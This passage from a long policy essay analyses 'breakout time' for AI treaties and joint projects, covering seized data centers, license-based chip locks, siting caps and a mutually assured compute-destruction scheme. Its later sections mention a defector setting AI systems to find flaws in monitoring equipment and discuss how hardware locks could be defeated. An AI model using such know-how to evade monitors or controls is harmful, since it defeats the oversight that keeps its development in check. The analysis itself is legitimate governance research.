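That is two or three times the year that the Iran deal aimed for, and the extra is mostly a safety margin, because AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment. The author wants the true figure to be at least a year so that slow institutions can react, but admits that a year is somewhat arbitrary. If negotiators aim for three years and are badly wrong, they might still get one year, whereas an error by the same factor would reduce a one-year target to four months.

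The Iran deal limited both centrifuges and enriched uranium, and this proposal likewise has two main controls, the number of chips and the strength of the permitted models. A stricter limit on one can make up for a looser limit on the other. In the proposal's example, which isn't based on a calculation, a pause allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 and a given number of chips might have about the same breakout time as one allowing an older Anthropic model, Fable 5.0, and twice as many chips. The limits would change with events. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the supervising body could order the destruction of the strongest permitted model and make a weaker one the new ceiling. If somebody published the weights of a model above the ceiling, the body could reduce the number of chips anyone was allowed to hold.

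By the author's estimates, meeting the proposed minimum breakout time would require giving up models that already exist. The author thinks full self-improvement is one to two years away at current rates, which is less than the minimum unless the longest estimate is right. To lengthen this, the author suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But anyone can download the best openly published models, which the author puts six to eight months behind. Destroying the private weights could therefore set a defector back by eight months at most, giving a breakout time of between a year and a half and a little over two and a half years. Researchers who had already built the stronger models would probably rebuild them faster than that, so limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the delay.

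### Why the last stretch may be the quickest

The author's central technical argument is that a partly finished AI speeds up its own completion. AI models already help researchers write code, run experiments and improve training, and each new model helps more than the last. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous system should therefore take less time than going from 60% to 80%. Uranium enrichment is different, because having half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up the enrichment of the other half.

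Like AI development, uranium enrichment goes faster toward the end, but only because partly enriched uranium leaves less work to do. The centrifuges run no faster. A partly developed AI both reduces the remaining work and speeds up the people and machines doing it.

Gan's model quantifies this effect for the period from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Gan assumes that, for the same compute, AI makes research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. At full speed the period takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the capability scale and three on the second. If an agreement froze AI at the halfway mark, a defector with the leader's resources would be about three months from Top-Expert-Dominating AI. By Gan's equations, the agreement would have to freeze AI about a tenth of the way along the scale to keep that defector twelve months away.

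Those figures come from assumptions. The AI Futures Project, for instance, chose the 18 months for a worked example. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, and AI companies take the possibility seriously. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might be designing and training its own successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

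In a joint project, a member's breakout time can shrink even if neither the treaty nor anyone's intentions change. As the project's models improve, a member that could leave with a copy, or with the methods for making one, would have less work left to reach whatever capability the others fear and would do that work faster.

### Whether forecasts can support the number

One objection is that nobody can forecast AI well enough to say that a given model is three years from danger. Iran's breakout estimate was based on more than a decade of data about one type of centrifuge. Nobody has yet built AI that improves itself fully autonomously, so there is no data on how long it takes to get there from today's AI.

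The forecasters' own forecasts support the objection. Members of the AI Futures Project use the same definitions and share a model, yet in August 2026 their median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. The earliest date was at most about 16 months away, and the latest was at least 40 months away. A threefold safety margin barely covers that spread, and each forecaster was also very unsure of their own date.

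A single forecast can also change abruptly. One input is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI must complete 80% of the time to count as an Automated Coder. In spring 2026 a forecaster at the AI Futures Project cut this requirement from three years to one, which the group said was because a single model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, was so impressive. A treaty limit tied to that forecast would have needed renegotiating within months.

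But the alternatives depend on the same guesswork. A government that accepts a freeze at today's frontier, or a cap on chips, assumes that the permitted level is far enough from danger without stating how far. Negotiators who state a breakout time have to reveal their assumptions. As with Iran, they can also use breakout times to rank packages of limits when the absolute figures are doubtful. If two treaties allow the same models and one allows half the chips, the stricter one gives a longer breakout time under almost any forecast.

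The uncertainty is also much smaller for some end points than for others. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, within the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight. Analysts can estimate a lag by comparing models that both sides have already released, but not when the end point is a capability that no model has yet shown. The objection is therefore strong against a treaty that promises exactly three years before self-improving AI, but much weaker against an estimate of how soon a defector could get within a year of its former partners.

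### A working definition

From here on, breakout time means the time from when a state openly leaves the joint project to when its own program is within a stated lag of the remaining project. Any other endpoint is named where it is used.

Open exit is the day on which the state publicly stops answering to the project, either because its notice period has ended or because it has seized the data centers on its soil. Notice before that day gives the other members additional warning. Secret preparation before that day shortens the interval that follows, so anyone estimating the interval has to state how much preparation they assume. In the December example above, the government got from seizure to goal in six months only because it had been preparing since January.

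The maximum lag has to be a specific number, because a program may get within twelve months of the frontier but never within three. A copied model isn't enough, because the defector must meet the limit, and be able to keep meeting it, with models it has developed since leaving. The state with 5,000 chips therefore hasn't broken out, although it has one of the best models in the world on the day it leaves.

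Under this definition, breakout time depends partly on how fast the remaining members progress. If they speed up, the defector may never get within the lag. If they stop, it will get there sooner, though perhaps not as soon as the lag alone would suggest. A short breakout time may therefore be due as much to the project's slowness as to the defector's strength.

Some cases need a different measure. For a secret program, the clock has to start with the first forbidden act, because the state never openly leaves the project. If the concern is a biological attack, a program two years behind the frontier may be good enough, so it is better to stop the clock when the program reaches a specific capability. If the US left a project like Forethought's, it would probably be within any reasonable lag behind the frontier from the start, so its former partners would need to know how soon it could gain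 a decisive lead.

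## Computing hardware on the departing state's soil

A member state that seizes a project data center may not be able to use the machines at first. Legal ownership, physical possession and working use of a data center can belong to different parties. The owner can legally sell the chips and claim compensation if someone takes them. Whoever has physical possession can lock the gates or truck the machines away. Working use means being able to run jobs on the chips, which takes passwords, software and people who know the system.

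These roles are often separate even without a dispute. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use them, according to *Colossus 2*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of large AI sites. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on.

A host state that seizes the hardware gains possession of it, and its parliament or courts can add ownership under local law within days. Being able to use the hardware may take much longer, and breakout time depends on that.

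### Multinational nuclear plants

In 2004 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked a group of experts whether several states should share the plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), lists host breakout as a risk, along with theft, diversion, leaks of technology and secret parallel programs. In a breakout, the host could expel the multinational staff, withdraw from the Nonproliferation Treaty, which would end inspections, and run the plant alone.

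The experts pointed to two existing companies as models. Urenco belongs to British, Dutch and German partners. The experts thought that closely overseeing its technology and staff, and dividing expertise among the partners, could make a unilateral breakout "extremely difficult". EURODIF enriched uranium only in France and sent the product to the states that had helped pay for the plant, so those states had neither the machines nor the know-how. France already had nuclear weapons, so a French takeover would have added little danger.

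Urenco's approach lets a host possess a plant without having everything it needs to use it. EURODIF's approach lets only one partner possess the plant, as Belfield's US-led AI partnership would with its hardware, which leaves the other partners dependent on that one. Iran bought an indirect stake in EURODIF in the 1970s and never received any enriched uranium from it. The IAEA experts concede that an arrangement can seldom fully guarantee both non-proliferation and supply. A middle-sized state that joins an AI project because it fears being cut off would have good reason to insist on hosting some of the machines, and hosting them would give it the means to break out.

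No host has ever taken over a multinational enrichment plant, so the experts' confidence in Urenco rests on its design and its good record.

### Where the compute is

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's future, puts Europe's share at 5%. That leaves about 13% for the rest of the world.

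Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. The American share would be about 12 million, more than ten times the figure Abecassis and colleagues gave for October 2025. They presumably counted only clusters that researchers had identified.

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but some of that compute is in other countries. For breakout, the size of individual sites matters more than how much compute a country hosts or its companies own, because a large training run needs chips that are wired together. The table compares the world's largest site by compute with three sites outside the US. The last column assumes that every chip at a site works on a single run of 10^27 FLOP, which takes 29 million chip-days.

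| Site | Host | H100 equivalents | Days for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,112,000 | 26 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 490,000 | 59 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase (due December 2026) | United Arab Emirates | 253,000 | 114 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 81,000 | 357 |

A country can host large amounts of compute without having an AI program of its own. Malaysia, for example, has no frontier AI company, but Epoch AI ranks Nusajaya fifth in the world by the power available to its computers.

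The last column covers only the final run, but the experiments before it also need compute. A method that helps a small model sometimes fails in a large one, so staff repeat promising tests at increasing sizes, and the largest tests can themselves need a lot of compute.

A defector that knows the project's methods can skip many of these tests, but not all, because settings tuned for one number and type of chip may not suit another. If the defector used half the chips in the first phase of Stargate UAE for experiments, the final run would take about 229 days instead of 114. A state with only enough chips for the final run would have none free to investigate problems with it.

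### How long building would take instead

How much time a seizure saves depends on how long the state would need to build a site itself. Finke gives about four months for the fastest build so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. Both figures come from Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI.

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis in four months and opened it in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. It used an existing factory and brought in mobile gas generators, while other developers in places such as Virginia waited more than five years for a grid connection, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects.

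The 12-month plan was for Colossus 2, which took slightly longer. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 28 February 2025. The first cluster was running by October, less than eight months later, with 239 megawatts (MW) for its computers. The site had 490 MW by April 2026 and 946 MW by mid-June. Epoch's gigawatt milestone also includes power for cooling and other equipment, which adds as much as 40%. The site therefore passed the milestone between April and June, 13 to 15½ months after work began.

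Most builders are slower than xAI. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an industry estimate of around 15 months for other companies' large training clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, gives expected times of one to 3.6 years from groundbreaking to a gigawatt of capacity.

Supplying power to a data center now often takes longer than constructing the building. At Meta's data center site in New Albany, Ohio, the first five conventional buildings took two to three years. According to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, Meta started work on five giant tents there between April and June 2026, and all five were standing before the two gas plants that will supply them were finished, even though the plants had been under construction for about a year. The Carnegie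 Endowment (2026) calculates that opening a data center a year sooner is worth paying at least double the American price for electricity. A government in a hurry has an advantage because it can waive permits and move its own projects to the front of the queue for grid connections.

All these builders could buy chips, however. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A state under a chip embargo could build the other $14 billion worth in about a year but have no chips to put in the halls. Seizing the project's chips would give it the one input it can't build or easily buy. The chips are also the part of the site the state could move elsewhere if the site were exposed to attack, though Epoch AI allows about 150 days between a finished roof and first operation to fit out a hall, install racks and connect the network.

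### Running a seized site

A large data center needs few people to run it. Meta expects its new campus in Lebanon, Indiana, to employ more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction but only about 300 afterwards, according to Data Center Frontier's *AI's New Land Grab*. A host government could probably persuade 300 technicians to stay, especially if most are its citizens.

The engineers who keep a large training run going would be harder to replace, and they may work in another country. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same fault rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Unless the software can detect the fault, drop the bad machine and resume from a recent saved copy within minutes, the cluster spends much of its time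 restarting.

The basic software is less of an obstacle. Drivers and firmware (the software built into the hardware) keep working without the manufacturer's help, unless somebody has installed a remote lock. If the administrators leave without handing over their passwords, the host can wipe the machines and reinstall everything. It would lose any code and weights on encrypted disks but keep the chips. Without updates, security holes would accumulate and support for newer methods would gradually fall behind.

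The type of chip also matters. Engineers around the world know how to program Nvidia's chips, but far fewer have worked with Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs, so a host that seized a site full of those might wait longer for its first useful run. A host that fell back on Chinese chips would have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

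A departing state would depend on a handful of companies for spare parts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Even South Korea, home to SK Hynix and Samsung, would need TSMC.

Some chips would get past an embargo, though. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. A defector smaller than China would have less money and fewer trading connections, but it would also need fewer parts. It could expect little from Huawei, which Epoch thinks will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's chips also use more electricity for the same compute. According to the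 figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, that site gets about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2.

Electricity is the input a government can most easily command. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would be about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, so one gigawatt would take roughly 1%, 2% and 3%. Any of the three could supply a single large site, if necessary by rationing other users. But the power plant must also be on the departing state's soil. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee and draws on gas turbines in Mississippi. If Tennessee and Mississippi were separate countries, a government that seized the computer halls would still have to find electricity for them.

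The chips in a training run need fast links because they have to combine their results after every batch of text, and one slow connection delays them all. A departing state would keep the cables inside a site on its soil, but some developers now spread runs over several sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* gives Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as examples. If a joint project trained across borders in this way, a departing host would have only part of the hardware. It could still train models, but it would have to divide the work again among fewer chips.

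No state has tried any of this with an AI cluster. If the staff stayed and the site could run on its own, a host might be training within weeks. If it had to reinstall the software and recruit a new team, several months seems more realistic.

### Russia's leased aircraft

The closest real case involves aircraft. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying more than 400 jets that belonged to foreign leasing companies, worth around $10 billion. EU sanctions gave the lessors until 28 March to end the leases. Russia barred the planes from leaving and passed a law that let the airlines put them on the Russian register. Bermuda, where many of the planes were registered, suspended their certificates of airworthiness. Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts and technical support.

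The planes kept flying, mostly inside Russia and to countries where the owners probably couldn't seize them. Airlines stripped some jets to repair others and bought parts through intermediaries abroad. Russian airlines carried 111 million passengers in 2021 and about 95 million in 2022, but by 2024 they were back to about the 2021 level.

The newest planes fared worst. In autumn 2024, two and a half years after the cut-off, about half of Russia's Airbus A320neo-family jets were idle, largely because the airlines could not get their Pratt & Whitney engines overhauled.

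The leasing companies received money because they legally owned the planes, but most of the planes stayed in Russia. In June 2025 the High Court in London ordered insurers to pay several of the companies a total of more than $4.5 billion.

This suggests that a seized cluster could keep running for years after official support ends. However, Russian pilots and mechanics were already operating the planes before anyone disputed possession. A joint project's data center would be comparable only if the host's own people ran it. If a foreign crew ran it, the host would have the hardware but not the staff to operate it.

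Chips are in some ways easier to keep running than planes. A chip failure doesn't kill anyone, so the operators can run chips until they break, and a site has thousands of identical servers to strip for parts. But one grounded plane doesn't stop the others from flying, whereas one faulty server can halt a training run on thousands of others until the software works around it.

### How long the chips stay useful

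The Llama 3 run gives a rough idea of how fast chips wear out. Faulty chips and their memory caused 220 of the interruptions. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or 9% a year. That overstates the loss, since a restart or a repair fixes many faults. Even at that rate, a cluster with no replacements would have three quarters of its chips after three years. Losses could be higher if the cooling or the network failed, since that could take out many machines at once.

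The growth of everyone else's clusters matters much more to a state that wants to keep up. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The 100,000 chips that made Colossus 1 the largest site in September 2024 would be 9% of Colossus 2. They remain useful, since Anthropic still uses Colossus 1.

If a state had seized a site the size of Colossus 2 in July 2026 and the seven-month doubling trend continued, the site would be only about 17% as large as the world's largest by January 2028. The construction plans that Epoch AI tracks imply slower growth, with the largest site reaching 3.7 million H100 equivalents by then, which would leave the seized site at 30% of that size. In both cases, new construction elsewhere would reduce the site's relative size far more than chip failures would.

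A small host would start much further behind. One of the smaller founders of Forethought's project, leaving with about 6% of the compute, would have a fifteenth of what its former partners kept. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the project's compute grew at that rate and the departing state added none, the state would have about one ninety-fourth as much as the project after two years.

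Seizing a cluster shortens breakout time more for a state that wants to reach one specified dangerous capability than for one that wants to stay within a fixed lag of the frontier. Keeping up with the frontier takes new chips every year, so a seized cluster soon stops being enough. A state pursuing a fixed capability can use the same machines for years. A training run that takes 114 days when the cluster is seized will still take about 114 days two years later, apart from delays caused by failed chips, and better algorithms should produce a stronger model from it.

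### The Gulf campuses

The nearest existing arrangement to hosted compute is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site within a five-gigawatt American-Emirati campus in Abu Dhabi. ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push* lists the partners as the Emirati company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and OpenAI says it developed the plan in close coordination with the US government. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI expected the first 200 MW to start operating in December 2026 and the full gigawatt, with about two million H100 equivalents, around January 2028. In April Epoch AI warned that the war with Iran could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

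The published terms divide control between G42 and American companies. When the two governments announced the campus in May 2025, the US Commerce Department said that G42 would build it and American companies would operate the data centers. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, with OpenAI as the user. The government announcements do not specify who could shut the site down in a dispute or what would happen to the chips if Washington withdrew its permission.

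If Epoch is right about G42, the UAE would not have to confiscate the chips, since they would already be on its soil and belong to an Emirati company. But the UAE would not be able to operate them, because Americans would run the site, much as Urenco's partners divide their expertise. That protection would weaken if Emirati engineers gradually took over the work.

Washington also has leverage through its control of future chip supply. Reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. If each chip equals about 2.5 H100s, as at Colossus 2, one year's allowance would roughly fill the first phase. The whole site would take eight years at that rate, so finishing it by 2028 would require more powerful chips or additional export approvals. If the UAE seized the first phase on completion, it would gain about 253,000 H100 equivalents and risk losing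 seven times as many that had not yet arrived.

That deterrent weakens as deliveries continue. By 2028 the UAE could have the full two million, nearly twice as many as the world's largest site has now, and leaving would then put only later upgrades at risk. Losing those would still matter to a government that wanted to keep pace with the frontier, but one that needed only a single dangerous capability, and had engineers who could run the site, might decide it already had enough hardware.

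## Remote locks, siting and destruction of hosted data centers

The threat to withhold future chips weakens over time, so the other members may look for a way to make chips useless after delivery. They could fit a lock that stops the chips when a permission expires, spread the machines so that no host has enough of them, or agree that someone will destroy the machines if the host leaves.

### Chips that need permission to run

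*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares a chip license to a temporary password. The license unlocks a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows until the operator obtains another. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. The operator can email the chip's ID to the license issuer and load the license file the issuer sends back.

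Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that might suit chips customers already own. A regulator holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign each license. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one. The license is a small file that names one chip, carries a license number and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip then goes through four steps:

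1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused license.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has accepted before, and that the signature is genuine.
3. It records the number, so that nobody can use the license twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops and looks for another license.

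A chip cannot compute without a valid license. Petrie's sample license grants 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about a week.

A host that seizes a data center can keep running the chips until their licenses run out. With weekly licenses, that is a week at most, but a host that had received a year's supply in advance could finish a large training run before the lock had any effect. The issuer therefore has to weigh the convenience to the operator of issuing licenses further ahead against the extra running time this would give a defector.

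Petrie would let chip makers distribute the license files but not decide who gets a license, because refusing one could bring them bad publicity. He also suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license, perhaps two thirds of an approved list, so that one stolen key isn't enough to issue one. In a joint project, the member governments could be the signatories.

Firmware locks are quicker to introduce, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger lock that builds thousands of tiny security circuits into each new chip. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of the area of a chip like the H100. Each circuit performs a small task the chip needs to work, such as routing data, and stops unless it has recently received a license. The circuit generates a new random number for each license and accepts only a signature for that number, so old licenses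 can't be reused.

The chips in this design are off by default and run only while they keep receiving permissions. When the permissions stop, the chips shut down without needing a signal, even if the host has hidden or disconnected the machine.

Petrie's main concern is a private group with about a billion dollars that secretly tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips. He treats a government that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them as a more ambitious case, which includes a host that has just seized a data center. A state that physically holds the chips may eventually defeat any lock on them.

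Nobody knows how long a state would need to break the remote lock on a data center it hosts, and it could start in secret while still a member. If breaking the lock took nine months and the state started six months before leaving, the lock would delay it by only three months after it left.

### Designs and available parts

Petrie's two designs are proposals, but some of the parts exist. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 checks its firmware at startup and protects against reinstalling older versions, and Petrie infers that the chip could probably support licensing. In April 2024 he estimated that a firmware version could be ready within 12 months at best, and a hardware version in new chips within two to four years. A government could order owners of existing chips to install the firmware update, or make the update a condition of buying more chips.

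Chip makers would probably not add hardware locks unprompted, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects that regulation or a treaty would have to require them. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) that equipment for monitoring a rival's data centers was still one to two years from being ready. By Petrie's estimates, a joint project that ordered hardware locks at the start of 2027 would get them in chips made from 2029 to 2031, so its first data centers would have to rely on firmware.

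### Off switches for every member

Refusing to renew a license has the same effect as pulling an off switch, so the rule for signing licenses determines who can stop the machines. In Forethought's plan, all nine founders would have access to off switches. The table shows how the outcome would change with the number of founders who must sign, if each has one signature.

| Signatures needed to run | Refusals that stop the chips | Partners a departing host must win over |
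|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 |

If one signature is enough, the host can license its own chips and the lock is useless against it. If all nine must sign, any one leader can stop every data center by refusing. Under a two-thirds rule, a departing host would need five partners on its side, and no founder could halt the others alone. But if signatures were weighted by equity, the US would have 52% of the votes and could stop everyone's machines alone, even under a two-thirds rule.

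A member might stop the machines for reasons unrelated to a breach. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a US-Chinese scheme with similar switches, points out that China might shut down everyone's compute if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. It also raises the possibility of an unstable president using the switch. In a joint project, a government losing an argument over money or military use could threaten a shutdown.

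A departing member might also keep its key. If all nine signatures are required, the leaver can halt its former partners immediately, which makes it easier to catch up with them. The remaining members would want to cancel the leaver's key, but they couldn't do so on chips already made, because Petrie's 2025 design fixes the public keys permanently in the circuit. Under a six-signature rule, the eight remaining founders could carry on, but three refusals would be enough to stop them, down from four.

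Accidents are a smaller problem. Losing every copy of the private keys would permanently disable the chips, and a broken communications link would stop them once their licenses expired. Petrie recommends storing backup keys in several places and making licenses valid for days. The members can accept licenses as long as a week, because a defector would need months for a training run.

Issuing separate licenses for each site would limit the damage further, because the members could refuse a license to the departing host's site and keep their own sites running. But they would still be giving one another the power to cut off a member that had done nothing wrong, and many middle-sized states would have joined the project to escape that risk.

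### Spreading the machines

A cap on how many chips each member hosts can slow a defector without relying on a remote lock. For example, a host with 79,000 H100 equivalents would need a year for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. If members wanted the final run alone to take a defector at least a year, they could set the cap at that number in the treaty.

Most projects would find such a cap hard to meet. A project with two million H100 equivalents would need at least 26 hosts. If nine founders shared the machines equally, each would have about 222,000 and could do the run in a little over four months. The cap would also have to be a number of chips rather than a share of the total, because a fixed share would give each host more chips as the project grew. If the project grew 2.5-fold in the following year, it would need more than 60 hosts to stay under the cap.

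Spreading the machines also makes them less useful to the project itself, so Abecassis and colleagues favored a few core sites. A project could compromise by running its largest training jobs across several countries and putting only experiments or customer service on single sites.

A cap provides a more dependable delay than a lock, because secret preparation cannot make 79,000 chips do the work of 250,000. However, better training methods would let the same chips produce a stronger model, and two hosts could leave together and pool their chips. A cap also does little against a state that already has a copy of a dangerous model, since running one takes only a few dozen chips.

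### Plan A: data centers that the owner can't defend

The most elaborate siting scheme appears in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the US and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, until 2040. Each country regulates its own companies rather than joining a shared project, but a country that withdrew could still keep enormous data centers and use them to race ahead, as it could after leaving a joint project.

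In the scenario, the two governments first declare their chips and put them in data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports the scenario's estimate that this could cover 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries then keep building data centers so that developers have enough compute to use AI designs that are safer but less efficient, and so that the economy can grow. If the deal breaks down, however, both sides could race much faster than they could have before it. The plan therefore provides for destroying the data centers built since the deal began, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction".

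In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said that new American and Chinese chips would need a regular code from the other country to keep running. The US would also build its new data centers in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its new ones in Canada.

If the deal collapsed, China could take over the American sites and the US the Chinese ones. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy their own chips before the other side arrived, so neither country would end up with the machines. He thinks this is much less likely to start a world war than a Chinese missile strike on data centers outside Washington. Some politicians distrust a technical lock, and others would never agree to build in Mongolia. Kokotajlo recommends using both the lock and the siting, and says he doesn't know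 which is less politically infeasible.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier proposed a looser form of deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. Plan A is due to credit that proposal. Under Plan A, however, both sides consent beforehand and put the machines where destroying them should kill few people.

After the destruction, each of the two countries would still have a reserve of compute in "cold storage", outside the other's reach. The reserves would match the amounts of compute that countries had before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the shares of the world total in 2040.

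| | US | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute under the deal | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Reserve stocks only | 80% | 8% | 12% |

Falling back on the reserves should let the two sides race as fast as they could when they signed the deal. They would have less progress left to make, however, because researchers would have learned better methods in the meantime, and Kokotajlo concedes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. The breakout time after destruction would therefore be shorter than it was at signing, by however much AI had advanced under the deal.

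Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats host countries such as Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography instead of sovereign states. Kokotajlo replies that other countries can take their place. He expects several to volunteer in return for money, the chance to see what happens in the data centers, or part ownership. Hosting would also give them power, since they could destroy the machines.

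A host country could also try to keep the machines. Mongolia has no AI industry and would have few people able to use them, but Canada has many AI researchers. Moving a data center abroad makes breakout harder for its owner and, if the host has the right staff, easier for the host.

### Objections to relying on destruction

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, is sympathetic to Plan A but doubts that destroying the hosted data centers would work. He uses the term "dry tinder" for the stock of chips that would build up during the deal and speed up any later race.

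Davidson first asks whether the other side would notice a breach in time. If AI can improve itself quickly on that many chips, even a few days could be too long. The defector might already have superintelligence, or might have copied its weights and new methods elsewhere just before losing the machines. It could also set millions of AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. He suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against doing this.

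Kokotajlo relies on openness to speed up detection. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he contrasts government auditors who visit once a month with data centers that publish their research logs in real time for rival companies, foreign governments and academics to read. Published logs would probably expose a company that did alarming research without hiding it. They would work less well against a government that had corrupted the logs, which is the case Davidson has in mind.

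The time pressure may also be less extreme than Davidson fears. He calculates that by 2040 the extra chips could compress a year of progress into as little as a day. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that some experiments take a week however many chips are available, so researchers can't make a year of progress in a day. If the commenter is right, a delay of several days would be dangerous but not necessarily fatal.

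Davidson's second doubt is whether the data centers could be destroyed fast enough. A prepared defector could fly in troops to hold its data centers and disrupt the other side's forces, and it might already have disabled the locks. He would ban each country from keeping any military presence in or near the country that hosts its data centers.

The locations of the two sites in the plan resolve much of this. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so American reinforcements would have to cross the airspace of one or the other. Chinese troops would have to cross the Pacific to reach Canada. This answer is less convincing once a third power catches up. Davidson gives the example of Europe, which would presumably put some of its data centers within reach of the US and others within reach of China. The US could then destroy only part of Europe's compute. It would have to trust China to destroy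 the rest, and China and Europe could also cheat together.

The objection that worries Davidson most is that a government able to destroy the machines might choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, but here that fear would protect whichever side broke the deal. If the US broke it, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Destruction wouldn't help China win, because the US would already be ahead and could have saved its weights. It would also cut China's compute from a bit more than half of America's to a tenth.

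Davidson argues that the two sides would have to destroy not only data centers but also chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. He expects companies to lobby against this far harder than Nvidia lobbied against export controls. Presidents change, public support for a slowdown may fade, and a government that was unsure might deliberate for too long. He suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centers automatically when they detect a breach. This would prevent hesitation but also eliminate the last chance to catch a false alarm.

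Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and says this is intentional, because governments shouldn't be able to wipe out each other's compute over a tariff. He thinks the threat would be more credible the greater the danger, so the most frightening projects would never start and governments would argue about the rest through ordinary diplomacy. He grants that a country might go ahead and build superintelligence while the others did nothing because they thought it would probably turn out fine. He still prefers that to the present situation, because the world would have had several more years to prepare.

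His reply works if governments judge the danger correctly. But he says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something very dangerous, and a destroy button doesn't help if its holder doesn't recognize the danger. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the same problem. It notes that radar can show whether a country has launched missiles, whereas experts, who seldom agree, would have to judge whether a rival's AI research has become intolerable. The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In a reply, the plan's side says it debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thinks openness plus the threat of destruction is still better than having neither.

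Davidson would rather start by banning new data centers and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. A defector can't use chips that were never built. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but he prefers to expand compute, because governments that change their minds can destroy chips but not knowledge.

### Delay for a defector, danger for a host

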